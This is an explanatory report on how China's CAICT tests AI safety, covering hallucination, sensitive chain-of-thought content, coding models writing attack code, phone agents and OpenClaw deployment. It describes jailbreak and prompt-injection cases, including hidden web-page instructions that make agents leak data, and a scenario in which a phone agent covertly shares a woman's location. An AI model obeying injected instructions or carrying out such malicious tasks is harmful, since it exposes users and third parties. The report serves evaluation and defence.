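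Good multimodal test items were apparently scarce. In May 2025, Zheng, Chen and colleagues presented a safety benchmark for multimodal models in *USB* and argued that existing ones fell short, partly because of poor data quality. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, but two members, Huiyun Jing and Jincheng Wei, were from CAICT. The team's criticism was aimed at the field in general and may not apply to CAICT's own test, but it suggests caution about any multimodal safety score from 2024, including CAICT's.

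In April 2024, testers asked eight language models about twelve subjects. In the fourth quarter, they attacked sixteen models, most of which could also process images. Because the two rounds were so different, comparing their results cannot show whether Chinese models became safer during the year.

### What a test of safety knowledge measures

CAICT's own test items are not public, but two of its researchers, Jing and Wei, worked with Tan and others on Chinese SafetyQA, a safety test made up of short factual questions that outsiders can inspect. The questions cover 7 main topics, 27 subtopics and 103 fine-grained topics, and the team tested more than 30 models on them.

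Tan and colleagues justify such a test by arguing that a model's safety depends on how well it understands safety knowledge, especially in law, policy and ethics. They say this knowledge helps determine whether a company can deploy a model safely and compliantly in a particular region. For a model sold in China, that largely means knowing Chinese rules, so Chinese SafetyQA is closely tied to the law, as they openly acknowledge.

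However, a model that can state a rule may not follow it. To take an example that is not from the dataset, the minimum working age in China is sixteen. A knowledge test asks for the age, and a model passes by answering "sixteen". To test the model's behaviour, the tester might pose as a factory owner and ask for a job advertisement aimed at fourteen-year-olds. A model could pass the first test and fail the second by writing the advertisement.

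Conversely, a model that refuses every request mentioning children and factories will refuse the owner even if it can't state the legal working age. It will also refuse a teacher preparing a lesson on labour law. The main benchmark would count both refusals towards the model's safety score. On a factual question, a refusal does not show that the model can answer correctly.

Knowledge still matters for safety, because a model's factual errors can cause harm without any attacker. If an honest employer asks for the minimum working age and the model's answer is fourteen, the employer may break the law by following it. Such mistakes are probably more common in everyday use than elaborate jailbreaks, and a test made up only of malicious requests would miss them.

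A high score on Chinese SafetyQA is a reason to trust a model's answers about safety rules, but only weak evidence of how it will respond when somebody asks for help breaking them. A model that can identify exactly which chemicals the state controls can warn a careless user, but it can also help a smuggler choose a substitute that is not on the list. A successful jailbreak also gets a model to act against a rule that it could still state correctly.

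## What did the 2025 tests find about hallucination, reasoning and code?

In 2025, CAICT tested models for invented facts, for problems with models that reason at length before answering, and for the misuse of models that write code. The coding results are the most serious, as CAICT found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Like most of that year's figures, this one is hard to interpret because English-language accounts rarely explain what it is a percentage of.

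Most of the results appear in two CAICT reports with similar titles, given here in ChinAI's translation. The "AI Safety/Security Research Report", from November 2025, covers reasoning models and code. The governance report, or "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (2025)", contains the hallucination results and is dated January 2026, despite the year in its title. CAICT's survey of the AI industry, also from January 2026, adds the size of the coding test.

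| Result | CAICT publication | Are the models named? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rates above 10% | Governance report, January 2026 | No |
| Sensitive content in 6% of reasoning processes | November 2025 report | Yes, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Harmful output up 200% under attack | November 2025 report | No |
| Risk ratings for 15 coding models | First results in July 2025; full results in the November 2025 report | Companies named, most scores anonymous |
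| Size and make-up of the coding test set | Industry survey, January 2026 | Does not apply |

### Hallucination

In its governance report, CAICT distinguishes factual hallucination, where a response contradicts the facts, from faithfulness hallucination, where it doesn't fit what the user supplied or asked for. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a contract with a 30-day notice period and the model gives the period as 60 days, that is a faithfulness hallucination, which checking general reference works wouldn't reveal.

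For factual hallucination, CAICT recommends comparing the response with authoritative sources or, for simple knowledge questions, with a database of standard answers. For faithfulness, the tester looks for contradictions with the user's input and the earlier conversation, then rates whether the model understood the request and kept to it. CAICT offers these methods as advice to developers. Its own test probably used similar methods, but the tasks may have been different.

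The results in the governance report probably come from the hallucination round of 8 May 2025, although ChinAI does not say so explicitly. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, with what ChinAI calls "a wide range" between them, but its text doesn't give the upper end. In the governance report, CAICT puts the rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models. It is unclear whether the fifteen included any multimodal models. These figures are of little use for choosing between products, because a language model that hallucinated 11% of the time and one that did so 60% of the time would both fit CAICT's description.

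A hallucination rate depends on how hard the test questions are, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers is wrong. For example, if half of a test's questions concern well-known facts and half concern obscure ones, a model that gets 1% of the first half and 25% of the second half wrong has an overall rate of 13%. Someone who asks only about well-known facts would see far fewer errors, while a specialist who asks about obscure ones would see more.

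The rate also depends on how "I don't know" responses are counted. If a model answers 600 of the 1,000 questions, responds "I don't know" to the rest, and makes 60 errors, its rate is 6% of all questions but 10% of those it answered. CAICT's phrase, "hallucinated output rate", suggests that it counts outputs, but doesn't make clear whether "I don't know" is counted as an output. CAICT warns in the same report that risks like hallucination are hard to standardise and quantify, and that tests of AI applications are hard to reproduce.

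Another hallucination test from 2025 was more useful to customers. *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025), published in September by the University of Hong Kong's business school, compared 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and named them. The researchers also separated factual from faithfulness hallucination. Their tasks included looking up information, recognising false facts, and noticing contradictory premises in a question. Two modes of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models close behind. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro models led the Chinese group but trailed the leaders by a significant margin.

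The HKU ranking also casts some doubt on CAICT's account of why models hallucinate. CAICT argues that progress on creative tasks, among which it includes mathematical reasoning and writing code, often comes with a loss of factual accuracy. It says hallucination is hard to eliminate because models generate probable text from patterns in their training data without real understanding. That may explain why hallucination persists, but GPT-5 came first in the HKU ranking in its "thinking" mode, which is meant for harder reasoning. If greater ability usually made hallucination worse, the strongest models should have done badly. One ranking can't rule out a trade-off within a particular developer's models, but it is evidence against a general one.

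CAICT's industry survey describes a real case of people acting on a model's false answers. Two American lawyers filed a ChatGPT-written brief that cited invented cases, and in June 2023 a federal court fined them and their firm $5,000.

### Models that show their reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, lets users read this text. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, tested the 671-billion-parameter version. According to ChinAI, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk".

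Visible reasoning creates a risk because a model can reveal something there that it leaves out of its answer. If a user asks how to make an explosive, the model might list suitable chemicals in its reasoning and then decide to refuse. A filter that checked only the final answer would miss the list, which the user would already have. The same could happen with political material that Chinese rules forbid.

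However, a chain of thought can involve a sensitive subject without doing any harm. For example, a developer would want the model to write, "The user wants to build a bomb, so I should decline." The 6% figure, as ChinAI reports it, doesn't separate such cases from real leaks, so the share of harmful reasoning could be much lower.

The significance of the figure also depends on the prompts, which ChinAI does not describe. If CAICT and Ant used ordinary questions, 6% is a lot, because a service that answers a million questions a day would produce 60,000 pieces of sensitive reasoning. But 6% would be surprisingly low if they asked about forbidden subjects. It would also help to know how often the final answers involved the same categories, because the reasoning may have added little to the risk if that rate was also about 6%.

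The simplest remedy is for the company running the model to hide the reasoning from users but keep checking it. This would also take away material that attackers can use. The Duke University attack that cut refusals to 4% worked by hijacking models' safety reasoning, and R1 was one of its targets.

CAICT's other result on reasoning models was that harmful output tripled under "inducement attacks". ChinAI's translation gives no starting rate and doesn't make clear what CAICT was comparing. The most natural reading is that CAICT sent one model requests with and without the attacks, and that the attacks tripled its rate of harmful output, which would show that they worked. But CAICT may instead have compared the model with an older one under the same attacks, which would suggest that the newer model was less safe.

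Neither reading shows that reasoning made the model easier to attack. To show that, CAICT would need to run the same attacks on a similar model that doesn't reason at length, since that model's harmful output might also triple. CAICT described the model it tested only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. R1 and several other models fit that description, so it would be a mistake to combine the 6% and the 200% into a single verdict on DeepSeek.

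The November report also includes a fault in R1 that researchers at Peking University discovered. A short prompt, "The distance between two paths in a tree", or random garbled characters could send the model into a chain of thought that never ended. Each endless answer takes up computing power that the operator pays for and other users need. The output need not be offensive, so a test for harmful content alone would miss the fault.

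### How the coding test worked

The coding test examined how models responded to individual requests to write, change or explain code. The potential harm is more direct here, since a malicious program can do damage as soon as somebody runs it. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT warned in November that coding models could enable autonomous, unmanned and wide-scale cyberattacks, a broader risk than the test covered.

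CAICT tested fifteen open-source models. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from the GLM family of Zhipu (now Z.AI), and two from DeepSeek. Anyone can download such models, so a tester does not need the developer's help.

According to CAICT's industry survey, the test set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, fourteen basic functions and thirteen attack methods. If CAICT combined every language with every function and every attack, each of the 1,638 combinations would have about nine items. This would give a broad picture of a model but little information about, for example, how one attack worked on one function in Python. CAICT does not say in the survey whether the July test used the whole set.

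CAICT divided the work into three tasks and looked for both unintended errors and misuse. The examples in this table are illustrative and are not CAICT's test items.

| Task | What the model does | An honest error | A misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Writes a program from a description in words | The program relies on a software library that doesn't exist | The user asks for a program that records a victim's passwords |
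| Code-to-code | Changes or translates an existing program | The new version drops a password check | The user asks it to turn a backup tool into one that steals files |
| Code-to-text | Explains what a program does | The explanation fails to mention that the program deletes files | The user asks where a company's program is easiest to attack |

Code-to-code may be the hardest of the three for a model to screen for misuse. The purpose of a request to write a password stealer from scratch is fairly clear, but a request to change where an existing program sends its files could come from an employee moving to a new server or from a thief, and the code might look almost the same in both cases.

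### What the coding models did

CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk, and put the group as a whole at medium risk. Most of the detailed results are anonymous, but at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because only four of the fifteen models received a better rating. The totals do not support a similar conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek, whose models could have received almost any of the ratings.

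The newsletter AI Safety in China gives four rates from the test. Its summary doesn't define the denominators precisely, so the second column below gives the most natural reading of each rate.

| Rate | What it probably measures | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 32.7% | Share of non-experts' text-to-code attempts that produced working attack code | Who the non-experts were, and how CAICT checked that the code worked |
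| 9.5% | Share of outputs that could do real harm without any changes | Whether this is a share of all outputs or only of the working attack code |
| Below 40% | Share of requests that models refused under advanced prompt attacks | Whether this is an average or applies to every model |
| 53.7% | Share of malicious rewriting requests that models resisted | Whether a clumsy failure counts as resistance |

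The denominator matters most for the 9.5% figure, which could be a share of all outputs or of the working attack code alone. If non-experts made 1,000 attempts and got working attack code 327 times, 95 outputs would be ready to use on the first reading and about 31 on the second. The newsletter's wording, "9.5% of outputs", slightly favours the first. Either way, most of the working code still needed changes before it could do real harm.

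As with the Duke University result, a low refusal rate does not mean that every other request succeeded, since some of the programs may have crashed. If the first and third rates came from the same requests, the models neither refused nor produced working attack code in more than 27% of cases. But the two rates may well have come from different requests, because one concerns non-experts and the other advanced attacks.

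In the code-to-code task, models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time. They made errors in the code-to-text task, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse there to be lower. That seems reasonable, because an explanation of a program can help an attacker but can't be run as an attack.

### How good were the safeguards?

Models that refuse fewer than 40% of malicious requests under advanced attacks are not reliably protected against misuse, even allowing for the uncertainty about denominators. CAICT tested open-source models that ordinary developers could download. Eleven of the fifteen were rated medium or high risk, so one or two unusually bad models probably don't explain the results.

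The risk ratings are less informative about safeguards than they seem, because a model can avoid producing working attack code either by refusing or by being too poor at coding to succeed. A small model that tried to obey every malicious request might be rated low risk because so much of its code was broken, while a model much better at coding that refused half the requests might do more harm by fulfilling the rest. The one "controllable" model was therefore not necessarily the best at recognising malicious requests.

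This also makes it hard to predict how newer models would score. If a developer improved a model's programming ability but left its safeguards alone, the 32.7% would probably rise, and the risk could too, because more of the code that the model agreed to write for attackers would work. To tell whether a model had become better at programming or more willing to help attackers, readers would need refusals and working code reported separately for each model.

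Because the models were open-source, their developers can guarantee little more protection than the refusals seen in the test. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that protect a commercial chatbot, or retrain it to refuse less. In its governance report, CAICT acknowledges that simple protections applied after release do not work well for open-source AI.

### How much would this help a real attacker?

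The term "non-expert" in the 32.7% figure probably describes requests in everyday language that contain no technical detail. CAICT is unlikely to have had amateurs type thousands of requests into fifteen models, so the figure probably doesn't measure what amateurs could achieve. The test would still be useful for showing that a user doesn't need to know the right jargon, but it wouldn't show whether the user could do anything with the result.

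The 9.5% is probably a better guide to the danger from amateurs than the 32.7%, since an amateur may be unable to repair code that needs changes. But even the 9.5% covers only one step of an attack, which is obtaining a program. An attacker also has to choose a target, adapt the code to the target's systems, get it past the defences, and avoid being noticed, and an amateur might fail at any of these steps.

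Skilled attackers, by contrast, can repair faulty code, so an output that CAICT counted as not working might still save them several hours. For them, the low refusal rate matters more, because any output other than a refusal may be useful. But they could also have written the program themselves, so they mostly gain speed.

The test also doesn't measure how much the models added to what was already available. To measure that, researchers would need to give some people a model and others only a search engine. If 33 of 100 people with a model obtained working attack code, and 25 of 100 did so with only a search engine, the model would account for only 8 of the 33 successes. AI Safety in China mentions no such comparison in CAICT's test.

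Other evidence from late 2025 was mixed. AI Safety in China describes PACEbench, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that tests how well models can attack networks of several computers with real defences. Seven frontier models could exploit some simple, isolated weaknesses, but they did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is based on those seven models and may not hold for the more capable ones released since.

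CAICT was more worried about tools already in circulation. In its governance report, it noted that KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools had spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025, and that users could set them up in under five minutes. ChinAI cites a separate analysis that found KawaiiGPT and a similar tool, WormGPT 4, gave low-level hackers plenty of help but were "technically underwhelming". This fits the coding results quite well. By late 2025, it was easy to get malicious code from a model, but there was much less evidence that the code would work against a well-defended target.

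### Newer models and the 2026 retest

The fifteen coding models are no longer a good sample of what these three companies offer. CAICT's industry survey lists DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 among the leading language models of December 2025. DeepSeek V3.2 came out after the July test, and GLM-4.5 probably came out too late to be included. Some versions of Qwen3 may have been among Alibaba's nine, but the accounts of the test give only model families. All three companies have released newer models since that list.

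The survey also reports that leading developers now build reasoning, coding and tool use into a single general-purpose model. This makes "coding models" less useful as a separate category. A chatbot bought for customer service may also be able to write malware, and a test limited to models sold for programming would miss it.

According to ChinAI, CAICT's invitation for its 2026 assessments included the safety of coding models, but it is unclear whether any results have been published. Running the new test on some of the original fifteen models would make the two sets of ratings much easier to compare.

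Retesting the old models is also useful because an attacker who finds a new open-source model harder to misuse can keep using the old version. Anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can keep it, whereas customers usually lose access eventually when a company replaces a model on its own servers.

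## How are agents, products and platforms assessed?

Customers can connect a CAICT certificate to a particular product, which they can't do with an anonymous benchmark score. But even a safety certificate may show only that the company has the right documents.

Agents are especially hard to assess. In early 2026, CAICT found that agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but that many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

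### The "trustworthy AI" label

CAICT set out what it means by "trustworthy AI", also translated as "trusted AI", in a July 2021 white paper written with a research institute of the online retailer JD.com. MacroPolo (2021), a think tank that studied China's economy and technology, listed the paper's five characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- reliability and controllability
- transparency and explainability
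- data protection
- clear responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

MacroPolo found this definition close to international ones and expected technical testing to be central to trustworthy AI in China. Some of the five are much easier to test than others. A tester can measure reliability by running a product repeatedly, but has to read contracts to find out who is responsible when it fails.

Beyond product quality, the white paper also recommended new legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence, according to CSET's introduction to an English translation (*White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). CAICT still names the paper among the foundations of its January 2026 governance report.

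Some of the certificates have been much narrower. In June 2023, a model from the security company 360 became the first Chinese language model to pass CAICT's assessment of "trustworthy AIGC large language model basic capabilities" (AIGC means AI-generated content), according to TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China* (2023). The assessment's name includes the word "trustworthy" but describes a test of basic abilities.

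A CAICT laboratory has also certified the language-model capability of a car-service platform. The laboratory says in CAICT's *CTTL issue the first certificate of LLM capability evaluation* that it wants to identify excellent products, and it invites car-service companies to help research the standards. The certificate gives drivers some reason to expect useful answers from the service, but no particular reason to think it will keep their location private.

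### What a company goes through

On 21 April 2026, CAICT launched an assessment of "skills", which are add-ons that let an agent do a particular job, such as filing expense claims. CAICT planned to review materials, test the technology and consult experts in May and June, and to announce the results at an industry conference in July, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026).

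The specification has 15 indicators, divided into more than 70 detailed items and three groups:

- **Trustworthy execution:** whether the skill works, produces reproducible results and has a standard interface.
- **Controllable invocation:** whether the operator can measure, change and stop the service.
- **Reliable compliance:** whether the skill meets requirements on access, identity and permissions, auditing and security.

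Only part of this assessment is about preventing harm. A skill that files every expense claim correctly would do well on execution, even if it let any employee read the chief executive's claims. That fault would show up only under compliance.

GMT8 Press does not list the documents a company must submit or mention any grades or pass mark. A company would presumably have to supply at least a technical description, a list of the permissions the skill needs, and access to a working version. It is unclear whether a skill must satisfy every item or whether strong results on other items could make up for a failure such as an operator being unable to stop it.

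### What a certificate can prove

An assessor can confirm that a feature exists, that a company has documented a process, or that a product's measured behaviour meets a threshold. The table shows all three checks for an invented example, a phone agent that can make payments.

| What the assessor confirms | How | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | Inspect the product | The phone has a setting that makes the agent ask before paying | The setting is off by default, or the agent sometimes ignores it |
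| A process is documented | Read the company's records | The company has a written procedure for deciding which actions need approval | Staff don't follow the procedure |
| Measured behaviour meets a threshold | Run repeated tests | The agent pays without approval in under 1% of attempts | Real users make requests that the testers didn't think of |

Measured behaviour is usually the best evidence of safety, but collecting it takes far more work than confirming that the approval setting exists, which an assessor can do in a minute. An agent that pays without approval 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 attempts with no mistakes.

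Assessors still need documents because they can't learn everything by running the product. For example, if an agent starts deleting a hospital's files overnight, the hospital needs to know whom to call and how quickly the supplier has promised to respond.

CAICT already measures the speed and reliability of some platforms, but not their safety. In its industry survey, it reports monitoring 11 Chinese platforms that offered DeepSeek-R1 to customers. Between February and September 2025, the average share of requests that went through rose from 87.01% to 99.36%, and the average wait for the first piece of text fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02 seconds. These figures are useful to customers, but a platform could achieve them while also answering requests for malware. Similar figures on harmful output would be much more informative about safety than a certificate alone.

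### The first assessments of 2026

By mid-March 2026, CAICT had invited companies to register for the year's first batch of safety assessments, which has five categories. ChinAI gives an example from each category but little detail beyond the titles, so the last column of this table is a plausible interpretation, not CAICT's own description.

| Category | Example | What the assessment probably examines |
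|---|---|---|
| Models | Safety of coding models | Whether a model writes malicious or faulty code |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models | Whether the software used to build models is reliable and protects data |
| Applications | Safety of AI smartphones | Whether the phone's AI protects personal data and acts only with permission |
| AI used for security | Automated security testing by agents | How well an agent finds weaknesses in other systems |
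| Infrastructure | AI coding autonomy rate | Either how much code AI writes unaided or how much a company wrote itself |

A good result would mean different things in different categories. A coding model should do well by refusing to help attackers, whereas an agent built for security testing should do well by finding weaknesses, which would also make it useful to an attacker. Two companies could therefore both advertise a CAICT "safety" certificate that they had earned in these different ways.

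The "coding autonomy rate" is the most puzzling of the five examples. It may measure the share of programming that an AI can do without human help, as the English suggests, or the share of a product's code that the company wrote itself rather than taking it from foreign or open-source software. The Chinese word normally translated as "autonomous", 自主, can also mean "independently developed", and the Alliance uses it in both senses in its writing on agents. An assessment of the second kind would fit better under infrastructure, but ChinAI doesn't print the Chinese title, so this reading is only a guess.

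In its 2025 test of coding models, CAICT rated only four of the fifteen models low risk or better. It is also unclear whether a poor result would stop a company from getting a certificate. If CAICT required a rating of at least low risk, eleven of the models would have failed. If it certified every model that completed the test, a certificate would prove only that the model had taken part, and customers would need to ask for the rating too.

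ChinAI described the batch in March, before the June and July testing, so its account contains no results or certificate holders.

CAICT's smartphone safety assessment is separate from China's grading scheme for advanced AI devices, which is based on a national standard introduced in May 2026. Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports that 66 devices from 17 companies received the first "Level 3" certifications under that scheme in July 2026. A phone with Level 3 certification may not have passed CAICT's safety assessment.

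### Agents that refuse to explain but agree to act

CAICT's first benchmark results of 2026 covered on-device agents, which run on a phone or other device and can operate its apps. AI Safety in China reports that the agents seldom generated harmful content, but that many "still struggle to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious task execution". The newsletter gives no sample size, tasks or rates, so readers can't tell how many agents struggled or how often each one failed.

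The finding is still plausible, because a model can refuse to describe a harmful act and then carry it out. Suppose a man named Daniel asks a chatbot how to track his girlfriend without her knowledge. The chatbot refuses because he has stated a harmful purpose. He then picks up her unlocked phone and tells its agent, "Share my location with Daniel until I turn it off, and mute notifications from the map app." The agent turns on permanent location sharing with Daniel and mutes the notifications.

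A filter that checks text for harmful content would not flag "Done". The phone's owner might also reasonably want each step, for instance so that her partner knows when to start cooking dinner. The agent has no information showing that Daniel is holding the phone. In this case, asking for the owner's passcode before sharing her location would probably protect her better than training the model to refuse more often.

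Other malicious tasks are much easier to recognise. If a user tells an agent to send a blackmail threat to a colleague, the agent has all the information it needs to refuse. CAICT's finding would be more worrying if most of its tasks were this obvious than if they resembled the location example.

*MobileSafetyBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for agents that control phones, argues that question-and-answer tests often miss dangerous behaviour by such agents, so it tests their actions in interactive phone environments. This is a reason not to apply CAICT's earlier chatbot scores to agents built on the same models.

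Refusal rates for agents also need careful reading. Suppose an agent receives 100 malicious tasks. It refuses 40, completes 35 and loses track of the other 25, and it writes harmful text in only 3 cases. Reporting only the 3% rate of harmful text would make the agent seem safe, even though it completed 35 malicious tasks. Like broken code in the coding test, the 25 failures aren't evidence of caution.

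*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* describes a test that distinguishes agents that recognise a risk from those that simply fail at the task. It presented eight agents with 700 risky moments from real phone use in more than 130 apps, and recorded whether each agent acted safely, acted unsafely or failed to do anything useful. If CAICT reported its results in the same three groups, readers could tell how many malicious tasks the agents had recognised and how many they had just failed to carry out.

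CAICT has another way of examining phone agents, which is to inspect their software. Its terminal laboratory built a tool called M-ARC, which analyses an app's code and models its behaviour. CAICT says the tool has 96 special rules, 47 of them for phone agents. Among the faults it looks for are:

- acting automatically without the user's confirmation
- misusing accessibility services, the phone functions that help disabled people and can also let one app control others
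- "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a tool the agent relies on

The laboratory had used M-ARC on two mainstream phone agents, which it did not name in the announcement, and had begun drafting an evaluation specification. The first-quarter finding about "many" systems probably came from a different test. M-ARC could catch a phone that lets its agent pay without asking, but a code inspection is less suited to finding out whether the agent's model would send a blackmail threat if asked.

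### The OpenClaw tests

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that became very popular in China in early 2026, where people call it "the lobster". It connects a language model to a computer's files, browser and command line, and users can instruct it through messaging apps such as WeChat. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had "relatively high security risks". In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins and of web pages with hidden instructions that could make OpenClaw leak data.

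The Alliance responded on 12 March, saying it would track the risks, organise training for its members and write a guide for companies that wanted to deploy the software, according to GMT8 Press' *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that by April the Alliance was also running security tests aimed at cloud providers, but it doesn't name the providers or give any methods or results.

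Cloud providers are a sensible place to start testing because many let customers install OpenClaw with one click, and the provider's default settings then apply to everyone who doesn't change them. If a provider turns off the command line by default, thousands of inexperienced users are safer without having to do anything. But testing providers does little for people who download OpenClaw and run it on their own computers.

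The guide (AIIA, 2026) describes what the Alliance considers a safe deployment, but it contains advice rather than test results. CAICT wrote it with seven companies, including Tencent's cloud business, Baidu and Huawei. It ends with a 52-item checklist covering installation, everyday use and shutdown. Providers assess themselves on 30 of the items and users on the other 22.

Most of the items concern features or documented processes. Providers should turn off high-risk tools by default and require human approval before the agent uses them. They should also promise to fix security flaws within stated times, and users should have a plan for an agent that gets out of control. A few items require testing behaviour. For example, after cancelling an access key, the user should try it again to make sure it no longer works.

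The checklist sets no limit on how often an agent may obey malicious instructions, so a provider could satisfy all 30 items while offering an agent that still follows hidden instructions on a web page. One of the checklist's few numerical requirements is that users keep important logs for at least six months.

The checklist is still useful, because limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage when it is fooled. For example, an agent that can read only one folder can leak only that folder. The guide also warns about several people sharing one gateway, the component that receives their messages and controls what the agent may do. If a payroll manager and a trainee share a gateway, the trainee may be able to use tools that only the manager should have. The guide recommends giving people with different levels of trust separate gateways and access keys. Such limits are probably more dependable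 than the model's judgment as long as agents can't reliably refuse malicious tasks.

The participating companies that sell these services know how customers install the software and which mistakes are common, but they have an interest in a checklist that their products already satisfy. Published test results would be the best way to find out whether the standard is too easy.

Other researchers have tested OpenClaw more openly. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers OpenClaw and five related products, including KimiClaw and AutoClaw, using 205 test cases and several underlying models. The team, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, argues that testing a model alone cannot reveal the risks that tools add. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability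 in OpenClaw and supplied a patch. The patch may have done more for users' immediate safety than a certificate would have, since it removes the flaw for everyone who installs it.

Companies may soon have to meet a safety standard for agents. In July 2026, China's national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard, "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求), according to a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. The standard would also apply to companies that don't register for CAICT's assessments. If it mainly requires features and documents, CAICT could make its certificates more valuable by adding measured refusal rates.

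## Which companies take part, and what follows from a result?

CAICT has tested the safety of models from at least eight Chinese developers, but those companies may not have taken part. Six of the eight models in the first round were open, so CAICT could have downloaded and tested them without asking the developers. The other two, 360gpt-pro and SenseChat-32K, were apparently commercial services. That makes 360 and SenseTime more likely to have cooperated, although CAICT could have used an ordinary customer account.

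Companies can take a more active part by helping to write the benchmark, registering a product for assessment, or running a test with CAICT. Ant Group, which tested DeepSeek-R1 with CAICT, is the only company known to have done any of these for CAICT's model safety tests. CAICT's January 2026 survey doesn't name the 30 or more partners that helped it build the benchmark, and ChinAI doesn't name any applicants for the 2026 safety assessments.

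The table gives the closest known link between each company and CAICT's safety tests. "No evidence" means that CAICT's January 2026 survey and the main English-language accounts don't mention a link. A company may still have taken part anonymously.

| Company | Role | What the evidence proves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open models tested | CAICT tested Qwen1.5 in 2024 and nine Qwen models in 2025 | *Chinese AISI Counterparts*; ChinAI |
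| DeepSeek | Open models tested | CAICT tested DeepSeek-VL-Chat in 2024, then R1 and two coding models in 2025 | ChinAI; ChinAI |
| Zhipu | Open models tested | CAICT tested ChatGLM3 in 2024 and four GLM models in 2025 | *Chinese AISI Counterparts*; ChinAI |
| Ant Group | Ran a joint test | Ant helped test DeepSeek's model, which says nothing about the safety of Ant's own | ChinAI |
| Baidu | Product assessed, but not for safety | Its cloud business passed a knowledge management assessment in March 2024 | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
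| Huawei, MiniMax | Models evaluated, but not necessarily for safety | Both were in CAICT's wider evaluations by March 2024 | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| Tencent | Helped write a checklist | Its cloud business worked on the OpenClaw guide, which is separate from the benchmark | The Alliance's guide |
| ByteDance, Moonshot AI | No evidence of safety tests | CAICT measured the general ability of their models | CAICT |
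| Phone makers | No company named | CAICT tested on-device agents in early 2026 | AI Safety in China |
| Telecom operators | No evidence | China Unicom researchers studied OpenClaw, but not with CAICT | Wang and colleagues |

Alibaba has the closest known ties to CAICT's safety researchers, two of whom worked with its staff on Chinese SafetyQA and USB. This makes it more likely that Alibaba was one of the 30 or more partners in the AI Safety Benchmark, but doesn't prove it.

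Participation in CAICT's general evaluations is much easier to establish. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. These evaluations cover ability and readiness for use as well as safety, so a company could be included without any safety testing. CAICT also monitored 11 platforms that offered DeepSeek-R1 and named them all in a footnote, including those of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. However, it measured their speed and reliability rather than safety, and published only averages.

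Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Signing doesn't show that CAICT has tested a company's models.

### Has CAICT tested foreign models?

The only foreign model that CAICT is known to have tested for safety is Llama 2, which was in the first round. All fifteen models in the 2025 coding test were Chinese. CAICT rarely publishes a full list of participants, so other rounds may have included foreign models.

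Lack of access doesn't seem to be what keeps CAICT from testing the safety of American models. Its December 2025 capability data includes GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and Grok-4. If CAICT could give these models reasoning problems, it could probably also test how they respond to requests for malware.

Without foreign models in the coding test, readers can't tell whether the medium-risk rating that CAICT gave most of the Chinese coding models is unusually bad or typical. Foreign models might do badly on questions about Chinese politics, which would make their overall safety scores hard to interpret, but that is a poor reason to leave them out of a coding test, because a password-stealing program is harmful in any country.

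### Why would a company sign up?

The most obvious benefit is advertising. When Baidu's cloud business passed CAICT's knowledge management assessment, a Chinese technology site's headline began "Highest level!" Safety scores can also be good publicity. ChinAI found an article promoting the performance of AndesGPT, a model from the phone maker OPPO, on SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2024, eight months after that benchmark's last update.

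This incentive is probably stronger for CAICT's certificates than for its anonymous benchmark rounds. Advertised certificates can also mislead customers. If ten companies apply for a certificate and six pass, customers will see six advertisements but may never hear about the other four. A company without a certificate may have failed or never applied.

Companies can also influence standards. In July 2024, CAICT invited organisations to help draft compliance guidelines for general-purpose large models, covering subjects such as data quality and privacy. A company that helps with drafting could try to make the rules fit its own product. For example, a company that keeps its logs for six months would already meet a six-month requirement, while a competitor that deletes them after a month would have to pay for more storage.

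A third benefit is a working relationship with people close to government. CAICT's governance report had four authors, who were affiliated with CAICT, the Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI. One of the Alliance's working groups has discussed a draft AI law, written by Chinese law professors, that would require safety assessments of "critical AI". A company in that group could learn about such a proposal early and object to parts of it.

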